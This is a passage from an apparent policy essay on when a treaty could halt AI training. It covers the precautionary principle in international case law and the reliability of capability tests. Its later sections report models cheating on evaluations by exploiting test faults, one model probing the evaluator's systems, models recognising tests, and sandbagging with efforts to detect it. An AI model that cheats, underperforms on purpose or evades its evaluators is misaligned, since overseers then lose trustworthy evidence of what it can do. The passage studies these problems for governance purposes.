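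The number of attempts has to be part of the claim. With a 1% success rate, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate must be under about 0.05%, and the developer would need roughly 5,800 failures in a row to show it. Running that many trials is feasible for short programming problems but very expensive for week-long research projects. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the model is trying to succeed.

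A bounded claim goes out of date when someone gives the model better tools or trains it further, so developers would have to renew it. It also covers only the dangers on the list, and Miotti argues that nobody has a complete list of them. If developers had to disprove unlisted dangers as well, they would again have to prove an unlimited negative. A fairer division would make developers prove the listed claims and the treaty body prove any other danger. Developers would still have to hand over their records and give inspectors access to the model.

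## The precautionary principle in international law

Miotti's rule that developers must prove safety before they train resembles older rules in environmental law based on what lawyers call the precautionary principle. Put loosely, the principle is that governments should not wait for proof of a serious danger before acting against it. Supporters of a halt on AI training would probably cite it to a council that doubted the test results. How much it would help them depends on which version they cited and whether the principle binds anyone outside environmental treaties.

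### The wording of Principle 15

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a UN conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. They agreed to apply a precautionary approach widely, each according to its capabilities. If the environment faces "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a government may not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against those threats.

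The damage can be serious *or* irreversible, so serious damage that can later be repaired still qualifies. "Threats" is much vaguer, because the declaration doesn't specify how likely the damage must be. A government cannot refuse to act just because it lacks full certainty, but it can still argue that the evidence is too weak to establish a threat.

The principle also limits the response to "cost-effective" measures, which normally means those that achieve a given result at the lowest cost, not those whose benefits exceed their costs. On that reading, a halt would qualify only if no cheaper measure, such as tighter security around the model, gave the same protection. The French text refers only to "effective" measures. The phrase about capabilities would put the heaviest duties on the states that know most about AI, chiefly the United States and China.

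Even when all these conditions hold, Principle 15 rules out only scientific uncertainty as an argument for delay. A government could still argue that a halt would cost too much or that a rival would cheat.

### Weak and strong versions

Other texts go further than Rio. The Wingspread Statement, issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists, calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established. It also puts the burden of proof on those who propose the activity. The UN General Assembly had endorsed a similar idea in its 1982 World Charter for Nature, with only the United States voting against. Under the non-binding charter, a risky activity should not go ahead until its possible harm to nature is fully understood.

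Ambrus (2012), in *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof*, treats a shift in the burden of proof as one of several interpretations of the precautionary principle and finds that the principle's meaning is still uncertain. The choice of interpretation matters for the model with mixed test results, which had an 8.6% chance of being able to do AI research without human help.

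| Version | Rule | Result for a model with an 8.6% chance of having the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Uncertainty does not excuse inaction | The council may still refuse a halt because of its cost |
| Action-requiring | A plausible, serious threat requires a response | The council must do something, but could choose more tests or tighter security |
| Burden-shifting | The developer must prove safety | Training stops if the developer needs 95% confidence, and continues if "more likely than not" is enough |

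A drafter who shifted the burden would therefore still have to choose a standard of proof.

### Acting on disputed science

In the *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), Australia and New Zealand asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to stop Japan from catching extra tuna in what Japan called experimental fishing. Japan said it needed the experiment to find out how well the stock could recover, and that the extra catch posed no further threat. The other two countries said the catch could endanger the stock's existence. An AI developer might similarly argue that it has to train a larger model to find out whether larger models are dangerous, although the training could itself create the danger.

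The judges wrote that they could not "conclusively assess the scientific evidence", but they ordered temporary limits four weeks after receiving the request. They told the parties to act with "prudence and caution". Australia and New Zealand had invoked the precautionary principle by name, but the tribunal did not mention it in its reasoning. Judge Tullio Treves wrote separately that precaution is inherent in temporary measures, whose purpose is to preserve the situation until another tribunal can decide the case. The second tribunal concluded in August 2000 that it had no jurisdiction, and lifted the limits.

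The Southern Bluefin Tuna case offers only limited support for an AI halt. All three countries agreed that the stock was severely depleted and at its lowest level ever, and they disagreed about the effect of more fishing. Governments still dispute whether further AI training is dangerous at all. The tribunal also stopped short of ordering a halt. It limited each country to its last agreed annual catch, which was 6,065 tonnes for Japan, and allowed experimental fishing that counted towards this limit. The closest equivalent for AI would be a cap on training runs at the largest size already reached.

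The European Union's ban on British beef exports was much closer to a halt. In March 1996 the British government announced that "mad cow disease" was the most likely explanation for ten cases of a new and fatal brain disease in people. A week later the European Commission banned exports of British beef to any country. The EU's highest court upheld the ban in 1998, reasoning that European institutions may protect human health before a risk's existence and seriousness are fully apparent. Exports resumed in August 1999. However, the Commission could cite ten human cases and already had legal powers over trade in animal products. No international body has comparable powers over AI training.

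### The burden of proof and the beef dispute

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina tried to use precaution to shift the burden of proof. Uruguay had authorised pulp mills on the river between the two countries, and one of them, Orion, had been running since November 2007. Argentina argued before the International Court of Justice that the countries' 1975 river treaty took a precautionary approach and that Uruguay therefore had to prove the mill would not seriously damage the river. Uruguay replied that reversing the burden would require explicit wording in the treaty.

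The judges sided with Uruguay on the burden of proof. They accepted that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the treaty but held that it did not reverse the burden, though they expected Uruguay to help provide evidence. Argentina won on procedure, because Uruguay had failed to notify and consult it properly, but lost on pollution. *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River* (Cariboni, 2010) reports that the court found "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had failed to take the required care. Cariboni thought the ruling exposed how weak the rules against polluting the river were. Drafters who want AI developers to prove safety should write that requirement into the treaty, since judges are unlikely to infer it from a general reference to precaution.

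The World Trade Organization (WTO) considered the principle's legal status in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998). The United States and Canada had challenged a ban by the European Community, the EU's predecessor, on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The Europeans argued that the precautionary principle had become customary international law, which binds states generally because they follow it in practice and accept it as law. The United States denied this and called precaution an "approach", while Canada considered it an emerging principle of law.

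The WTO's appeal judges declined to decide who was right. They held that precaution could not override the trade rules' requirement to base health measures on a risk assessment, and the ban failed that requirement. Article 5.7 of those rules separately allows provisional measures when evidence is insufficient. The Europeans kept the ban and accepted retaliatory tariffs. The ban was still in force more than a decade after the ruling. *The Precautionary Principle in the SPS Agreement* (2009) reported that WTO members had not agreed on how much caution was adequate.

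Part of the ruling still helps supporters of a halt. The appeal judges accepted that a responsible government may act in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from a qualified and respected source. But the opinion must address the risk in question. One scientist had estimated that about one woman in a million would develop breast cancer from eating hormone-treated meat. The judges found this insufficient, partly because he had not specifically studied hormone residues in meat. A council that followed this reasoning could act on the warnings of a minority of AI researchers, but would want evidence about the kind of model it was considering, not only general arguments about superintelligence.

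### Custom, treaty rule or guide

Two advisory opinions, which are authoritative but not binding, have since given precaution more legal weight. ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) concerns governments that sponsor companies exploring for minerals on the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. The mining regulations require these governments to apply Principle 15, which makes it binding on them even though it is not binding by itself.

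The tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber also held that precaution applies to these governments outside the regulations, as part of their duty of due diligence. This duty requires them to take all appropriate measures to prevent damage, but not to guarantee that none occurs. The duty applies when the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The chamber also saw a trend towards precaution becoming customary law. The American Society of International Law described this in a commentary as perhaps the most significant part of the chamber's reasoning on precaution.

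The ICJ took up the chamber's wording in July 2025, in its advisory opinion to the UN General Assembly on states' duties concerning climate change. The court agreed that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of risk. In setting out the law most relevant to climate change, it listed the duty to prevent significant environmental harm as binding custom and precaution as one of the "guiding principles" that help interpret other rules. It added that these principles are not standalone obligations under the climate treaties.

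Foster, in *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, praises the ICJ for explaining carefully how precaution affects both treaties and customary law. She also points to a separate opinion by Judge Hilary Charlesworth, who emphasised the principle's role and linked it to the duty to assess environmental impacts.

Precaution is a binding rule where states have put it in a treaty or in binding regulations, and a guide to interpretation in much of the remaining environmental law. Whether it is also binding as customary law is still disputed, but this matters less than it once did, because a state that ignores a plausible environmental risk can breach its customary duty of due diligence either way.

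### The argument for an AI halt

Someone who wanted to base a halt on Principle 15 would need three premises:

1. Further training could cause serious or irreversible harm.
2. There is some scientific basis for expecting this harm.
3. A halt is a proportionate response.

If all three are true, scientific doubt is not a good reason to postpone the halt.

The premise about harm is the easiest to defend. Human extinction would be irreversible, and so would the theft and copying of a dangerous model's parameters. A biological attack by a novice with AI help would be serious even if governments contained it. The research clause needs a longer argument because the harm would come only if the feedback loop later led to systems that people could not control.

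The strength of the scientific evidence depends on the danger. A council could easily call the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra plausible indications of a risk from cyberattacks. For a runaway feedback loop in AI research, the evidence consists more of forecasts and of models' progress on research tasks. This probably still meets the seabed chamber's standard, which requires only plausible indications of risk, but it is much weaker than the evidence behind the climate opinion, where the ICJ could rely on decades of research reviewed by the IPCC and on harm already occurring. The seabed chamber was answering general questions and did not have to apply its standard to disputed facts, so nobody can be sure how little evidence its judges would have accepted for a measure as burdensome as a halt.

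Proportionality is the hardest premise to defend, because a halt has to be compared with milder measures. If restricting access and guarding the parameters would prevent most attacks by outsiders, a halt adds little protection against them at great cost. The usual safeguards do little to limit automated AI research, however, so a halt is easier to justify as a precaution under the research clause, even though the scientific basis is weaker there. A halt that exempted small medical models would also be easier to defend than one that stopped all training, provided that inspectors could distinguish the exempt models from others.

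The argument also assumes that the principle covers AI, but the wording of Principle 15 suggests otherwise, since states agreed to it "in order to protect the environment". A treaty about superintelligence would hardly rest on the chance that an engineered disease might also kill wildlife. In the beef cases, governments and courts extended precaution to human health, but under trade and European law that already covered food.

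A better legal route starts from the general duty of due diligence. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. That duty was not specific to the environment, but in *Pulp Mills* the court traced the duty to prevent environmental harm back to it. If the older duty covers a developer whose model could cause a disaster abroad, judges could interpret it in light of precaution, as they have done for pollution. No court has tested this argument, and it would only require each government to supervise its own developers. To give a council the power to stop training everywhere, states would still need a treaty, and they could write whatever version of precaution they wanted into it.

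### When both choices are risky

Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that weak versions of the principle are sensible but nearly truisms, while strong versions are paralysing. If a government must reject any course that might cause serious harm, it has to reject both the activity and its regulation. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from unsafe drugs, but also delays drugs that would have saved lives. Sunstein thinks people miss the contradiction because they focus on the danger that is easiest to picture and overlook the others.

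Opponents of a halt on AI training could invoke precaution as sincerely as its supporters. If a halt blocked a frontier model that would have helped scientists find a cancer drug two years earlier, the patients who died in those two years would suffer an irreversible harm, and a strict precautionary rule would forbid the halt. A halt might also give a country outside the agreement time to catch up and build a dangerous system with fewer safeguards.

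The ICJ has acknowledged that protective measures can themselves be dangerous. In its climate opinion, it told states to use risky technologies with "prudence and caution" and to share information, partly to reduce the chance that a measure against climate change would harm other countries. Foster reads this as a warning against acting alone, for instance by trying to reflect sunlight away from the Earth. An AI halt by one country would raise a similar concern if it left a more reckless country in the lead.

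One reply to Sunstein's objection that the principle leads to paralysis is to limit it to catastrophes, and he supports a version of this himself. If only extinction or the collapse of civilisation counts, the harm from delaying new medicines cannot block a halt. A council would still have to consider the resulting deaths when it decided how long the halt should last and what to exempt. The limit also does not resolve the objection that a rival might build superintelligence during a halt, since that could be just as catastrophic.

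In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel analyses each version of the principle as a combination of a harm, a level of evidence and a recommended response. He argues that the response must be proportional, which requires it to be both consistent and efficient. A response is consistent if the same version of the principle would not also forbid it. Efficiency means that governments should prefer the least damaging of the consistent responses.

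Suppose a treaty requires action against any course with at least a 1% chance of catastrophe. The council puts that chance at 3% for continued training and 2% for a halt that leaves out a major rival. The halt fails the consistency test because the same rule would forbid it. If the rival joins and the halt's chance of catastrophe falls to 0.5%, the halt passes. Under Steel's test, an international halt is therefore much easier to justify than a national one.

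The test cannot settle every case. In the example without the rival, a 2% chance of catastrophe is better than 3%, but the 1% rule rejects both. The council could raise the required probability to 2.5%, which would permit the halt, but a council that can adjust the figure for each case can get nearly any result. It could also look for a response with less than a 1% chance of catastrophe, such as a joint cap on the largest training runs that the rival might accept. If it found none, it would have to compare probabilities and costs to choose the less dangerous course, as in the basic rule for false alarms and missed triggers. Steel does not regard weak versions of the principle as trivial, because they rule out decision procedures that can always justify waiting for better evidence.

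### The evidence the principle requires

The precautionary principle requires relatively little evidence before action. The Seabed Disputes Chamber and the ICJ share wording that requires a government to respond once there are plausible indications of a serious risk. This is probably less demanding than "reasonable grounds to believe", the standard UN investigators use, because it concerns evidence of the risk rather than of the capability itself.

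The minimum does not determine when the council should order a halt. In the climate opinion, the ICJ said that the required level of care depends on the probability and seriousness of the harm, and that it rises when science generally recognises the harm as highly probable. The court also expects states to actively seek the scientific information they need. At the lower levels of required care, governments might have to pay for better tests or delay a larger training run. None of the rulings attaches a percentage to any level of care.

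A treaty that only required its council to "apply the precautionary principle" would leave the standard of proof almost entirely open. A government could not insist on certainty, or on the ICJ's "fully conclusive" evidence, as a condition for any action. But a council that halted training at a 2% probability and one that waited for 50% while ordering new tests could both claim to follow the principle.

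## How far capability tests can be trusted

A council needs reliable test results whether it halts training at a 2% probability or waits for 50%. Their reliability depends heavily on how much effort the testers put into elicitation, which means getting the model to do its best. Elicitation includes writing good prompts, supplying tools, training the model further and giving it more computing time. The elicitation gap is the difference between what the testers got a model to do and what it could do.

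This gap can reverse a decision. In the example of the 1,000 models, the council started with a 5% probability that a model could do AI research without human help, and a negative result on a test with 80% sensitivity lowered it to 1.2%. Suppose weak elicitation cuts the sensitivity to 50%, while the false-positive rate stays at 10%. The test now misses 25 of the 50 models that have the capability, and gives a correct negative result for 855 of the other 950. The probability that a model with a negative result has the capability is therefore

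25/(25 + 855) ≈ 2.8%

Under a 2% threshold, this result is no longer enough to clear the model. The test would need a sensitivity of at least 65%, and the council will rarely know the test's true sensitivity. If the council thought 50% and 80% equally likely, a negative result would leave the probability at about 2.0%, almost exactly at the threshold.

Tests can also overstate a model's capabilities. If undetected cheating doubled the false-positive rate to 20% and the sensitivity stayed at 80%, the chance that a model with a positive result has the capability would fall from 30% to 17%. A council with a 2% or 5% threshold would still halt training after a positive result, but it would do so for twice as many models that lack the capability.

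### Tasks and tools

Testers begin by choosing tasks that stand in for the danger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where a model must carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Tasks like this can make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* points out that the network has no active defenders and that a model pays no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing the attack doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

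Tests can also miss an ability that a model has. AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, tests attacks on industrial equipment. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, got stuck on the ordinary office computing sections, so its failure to complete the test revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. Other tests are too easy. In AISI's collection of narrower cyber tasks, only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so its score shows only a minimum for its ability. Errors in the tasks, like those in FrontierMath, also distort results.

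The testers then connect the model to a harness, the software that passes it information, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. The choice of harness can greatly change the model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a player must work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Even when the testers set Astra's reasoning effort to none, it scored 96.7% with the second harness.

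ARC Prize considers both scores valid. The standard harness compares models from different developers on equal terms, while the other shows how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. A treaty clause about what a model *can* do normally needs the second kind of evidence. If a treaty had set its trigger at a score of 80%, a council that looked only at the standard harness would have missed it.

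People also compare scores from different harnesses without noticing. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated next to the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness, a comparison TNW had made itself. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

OpenAI found the cause of the low scores in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the harness retained the model's reasoning and summarised its history instead of deleting the oldest part. OpenAI investigated because a model that could solve open problems in mathematics was doing badly at puzzle games. It had a commercial reason to want a better score, whereas a developer facing a halt might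 not examine a strangely low one. The treaty body would need its own engineers who knew which settings each developer uses in its products.

A harness can also make a model look more capable than it is. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third set-up, where it could write and run code, and described the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools. If the harness in a test for the research clause contained a research plan written by engineers, their work would be counted as the model's.

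### Prompts and further training

Testers can ask a model to break a problem into parts, have it produce several answers and pick the best, or let several copies criticise one another. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and finds that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. In a different kind of test, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts that worked well for one model produced results close to chance with others. A single standard prompt can therefore favour some models over others. A prompt that contains hints can also raise the score above what the model would achieve for an ordinary user.

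AISI's protocol cites earlier research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. On those figures, a model trained with MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP could, with good elicitation, match a poorly elicited model trained with between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The danger from models below a computation limit therefore also depends on elicitation.

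A model may also score badly because its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, therefore recommends testing models whose safeguards do not suppress their abilities. Testers can also train the model on examples of the task, which may restore a skill that no prompt brings out. With enough examples, though, they may be teaching it a new skill. Drafters could state how much extra training counts as part of the test. The research clause needs to allow a lot of it, because the developer can train its own model further at any time.

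### The computing budget

Testers usually limit the total number of tokens a model may read and write on each task. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. If the model reaches the limit before it solves the task, the attempt counts as a failure, even if the model was close to a solution.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need rather than how long the model can run. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised the leading models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. Changing this one setting produced a sevenfold elicitation gap.

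Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are the most relevant to the research clause. No model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on AISI's two networks and found no budget at which performance stopped rising.

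*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models far more tokens than testers usually allow and found that larger token budgets don't always help.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
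| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and its margin of error is almost as large as the gain. Even so, benchmarks differ enough that a council can't correct for small budgets by adding a standard number of points. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. Newer models also tend to gain more from it, so a budget that was large enough for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

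### What ten attempts can establish

Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets and how testers count them. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers to each problem and usually counted the problem as solved if any answer was right. In half the runs, they told the model whether each answer was correct. With this feedback, the larger budget raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 15.5 points, compared with 8.3 without it. In practice, a user may not be able to tell which of several answers is right. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

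An AI system doing research gets some feedback, since an experiment either improves a model or doesn't. But nobody tells it which questions are worth asking, so a test score that relies on correct-or-incorrect signals probably overstates how well it can work without human help.

Testers often make only a few attempts at the longest tasks because each attempt is expensive. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one such task, The Last Ones, finishing it in 3 of 10 runs. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10.

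The newer version succeeded twice as often, but ten runs of each version are weak evidence that it was better. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 runs, one version or the other would have had at least six of them about 37% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% for the version that succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, and 26% to 88% for the one that succeeded in 6. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs, which is further evidence that it was better.

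Suppose a treaty defined "can" as succeeding in at least half of all attempts. Neither result would show with confidence whether the model met that threshold. Even ten failures in a row would not prove much, since a model with a 26% success rate would fail all ten about 5% of the time. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the range of plausible success rates would narrow to between 21% and 40%, clearly below half. But AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run, so the testers might need 10 billion tokens for one task.

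If a clause depended only on whether the model could complete the attack at all, one success would be enough to show that it could. An attacker who can keep trying may not care much whether the success rate is 30% or 60%.

### Scoring a model that cheats

METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures time horizons on more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and usually reports the 50% time horizon. In June 2026 it could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

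| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range its tasks can measure |

Each rule for scoring attempts in which a model cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding them, as METR explains, removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. This is why the upper end of the second range is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

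If a treaty set its trigger at a 50% time horizon of 30 hours, training would continue under METR's usual rule and stop under the other two. Thirty hours also falls inside both confidence intervals, so even after choosing a rule, the council would be unsure whether the trigger had been met.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in AI progress. Under the invented clause, this would be a negative finding based partly on the developer's own results. The conclusion was reasonable, but the trend is poor evidence against a sudden jump in ability, and a council would most need a reliable test when such a jump happens.

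Models other than GPT-5.6 Sol also cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July, reports that every model AISI checked for cheating had attempted it in some cyber tasks. The models did not reliably admit this when testers asked, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability score, which takes time, and acknowledges that it may still miss some cheating. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. Such an attempt should earn no points on the original task, but a council could still treat it as evidence about the model's cyber abilities.

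A treaty could require testers to publish two scores, one counting cheating as failure and the other as success. If both scores fall on the same side of the trigger, the council doesn't need to choose between them. If they fall on opposite sides, the testers should repair the faulty tasks and run them again.

### Models that recognise a test

Many models can detect that they are probably being tested. Li and colleagues collected 746 records of AI conversations and work sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and had 12 models judge which were tests. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

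This experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they then behave differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a much lower figure from Anthropic, which found that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of the transcripts from one evaluation. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

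The concern with capability tests is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American think tank IAPS, gives a possible motive. A model that shows a dangerous ability might face closer scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal from use. A halt would add another consequence. AISI searched its past test runs for overt signs of sandbagging and found none, although it did find some mild refusals and models that recognised they were being tested. The search is reassuring about clumsy sandbagging, but it is weak evidence against sandbagging that is well hidden.

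Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well experts could detect hidden underperformance. One team prepared five models, of which two underperformed under certain conditions and three were honest. A second team had to work out which was which. After 160 person-hours of examining the models without training them, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly and had wrongly judged all three honest models to be underperforming. After another 80 person-hours, in which it was allowed to train the models, it had classified two of the five correctly, still worse than guessing.

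Training on a single correct example of the task restored the full performance of every model that had been deliberately underperforming. Identifying those models was much harder. The same training also improved some of the honest models, so improvement was not a reliable sign of deliberate underperformance.

This second problem is less serious for a halt trigger, because the council has to decide what the model can do, not whether it was hiding anything. If training on one example brings out a dangerous ability, anyone who controls the model can train it that way, so the higher score is more relevant, whatever caused the lower one. Testers could include this kind of training in every important test without accusing anyone.

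Taylor and colleagues used questions with clear correct answers, but an example for the research clause would have to be a complete and successful research project, and one might not be enough. They warn that performance may be easier to restore in models that people deliberately made to underperform than in a model that underperforms for its own reasons. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports finding systematic changes in a model's internal computation during sandbagging and using them to recover some of the suppressed ability. This method could eventually give testers evidence that does not depend on the model's answers, but nobody has shown that it works on a frontier model that started sandbagging without human instruction.

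Models that recognise tests cause more trouble if a treaty's clause is about unacceptable risk, because the council must then judge how a model behaves as well as what it can do. *The Evaluation Differential* notes that when OpenAI trained models not to act covertly, the models also became more aware of their situation. Part of the improvement in their behaviour may have come from recognising the tests.

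### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to require a minimum amount of elicitation before a negative result counts. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by raising a model's token budget until the model stops solving harder tasks. A rule based on this method would stay useful longer than a fixed number of tokens. It could also cover tools and further training if testers had to show that their last few improvements made little difference.

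How much effort testers should put into testing a model's capabilities depends on who might use it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company's promise to match the resources of the people who might misuse its model. For a clause about amateurs making weapons, that could mean a modest budget. Under the research clause, the relevant user is the developer, so testers would have to match some of the best engineers and largest computing clusters in the world.

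That would be expensive, since a single week-long project may take billions of tokens. AISI's *Optimal stopping* adds that testers have less time as companies release models more quickly. *Knowing When to Stop* describes a method that saves trials by no longer repeating a task once its result is precise enough. In validation runs, it removed between 57% and 97% of the planned trials without changing the overall conclusions. It might save less when testing for dangerous capabilities, because it is more cautious when rare successes matter.

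Even thorough testing leaves some doubt about what a model can do. Google DeepMind concedes in its paper that testers will always be able to improve a model's performance, so they have no clear point at which to stop. A score that has levelled off with one harness may rise with another.

Independent repeat tests can help with this. In the example, a second negative result from a different team, whose test also has 50% sensitivity, would lower the probability from 2.8% to 1.6%, below the 2% threshold for clearing the model. If both teams used the same inadequate harness, the probability would stay at 2.8%. Repeat tests also take extra work and produce more false alarms if either team's positive result can start a halt.

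Governments have begun to cooperate on testing. The International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2025), in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, describes tests of AI agents that institutes from several countries ran together that year. In July 2026 the network published its first guidance on good practice. AISI (2026) lists the network's ten members, which do not include China. Even with shared guidance, at least one team should be free to choose its own methods, so that a mistake in the guidance doesn't affect every result.

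Outside testers also need the right to publish, and a treaty should not leave that right to a company's goodwill. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol discloses that OpenAI reviewed it before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its findings.

Another approach is to judge a model by the upper end of the confidence interval for its success rate. The first version of Mythos Preview would then be scored at 65% instead of 30%, which is above a 50% pass mark. This rule causes more false alarms when a test is imprecise, but it gives developers a reason to pay for more runs, since 30 successes in 100 would lower the upper end to 40%. It does not correct for weak elicitation, because even a hundred runs with a poor harness would only measure how well the model performs with that harness.

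A safety margin can allow for errors that more test runs won't remove. If governments consider a 14-hour time horizon dangerous and think their testers may be underestimating time horizons sevenfold, they could set the trigger at 2 hours. In February 2026 AISI estimated that time horizons on its cyber tasks were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold margin would bring the halt forward by about 13 months, which would be a serious loss if the testers had already elicited the model's full ability. It would usually be better to spend more on testing first and use a smaller margin for the remaining doubt. But nobody knows how large that margin should be, because the gap between measured and full ability varies between tasks and seems to grow with newer models.

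No margin will stay adequate forever. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 tripled without any change to the model, so negative findings should expire, perhaps after six months or when a new technique produces large gains on similar models. The treaty body would then have to retest a growing number of old models, and each retest would risk another false alarm.

Retesting also helps only if someone can still act on the result. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may have copied. A model should therefore face the most demanding tests, with the widest margin, before its developer publishes its parameters.

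## Whether early warning signs should be enough

Capability tests have the weakness MIRI pointed out, since they can only be positive once a dangerous model exists. A treaty could instead require a halt when a precursor signal appears, meaning an observation that tends to come before the dangerous capability. This would give governments more time, but they would sometimes stop training because of a danger that never arrives.

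### Five kinds of signal

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, groups the indicators for automated AI research into measures of broad ability, benchmarks specific to AI research, and signs inside AI companies. A treaty covering other dangers would also need to consider incidents and growth in computing.

| Signal | Example | How it could appear without the dangerous capability |
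|---|---|---|
| Component skills | A model reproduces the results of published papers | The model cannot choose a worthwhile question |
| Trends | The length of task that models can complete keeps doubling | The trend flattens before it reaches the danger |
| Automation of AI research | AI does a growing share of a developer's own research | People still set the direction, and progress speeds up only a little |
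| Incidents | Agents break out of a test environment | The environment was badly secured |
| Growth in computing | A developer starts using far more chips | The developer is serving more customers |

Component skills are the easiest of these to test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. Reproducing research is a prerequisite for original research, but it doesn't involve choosing a topic.

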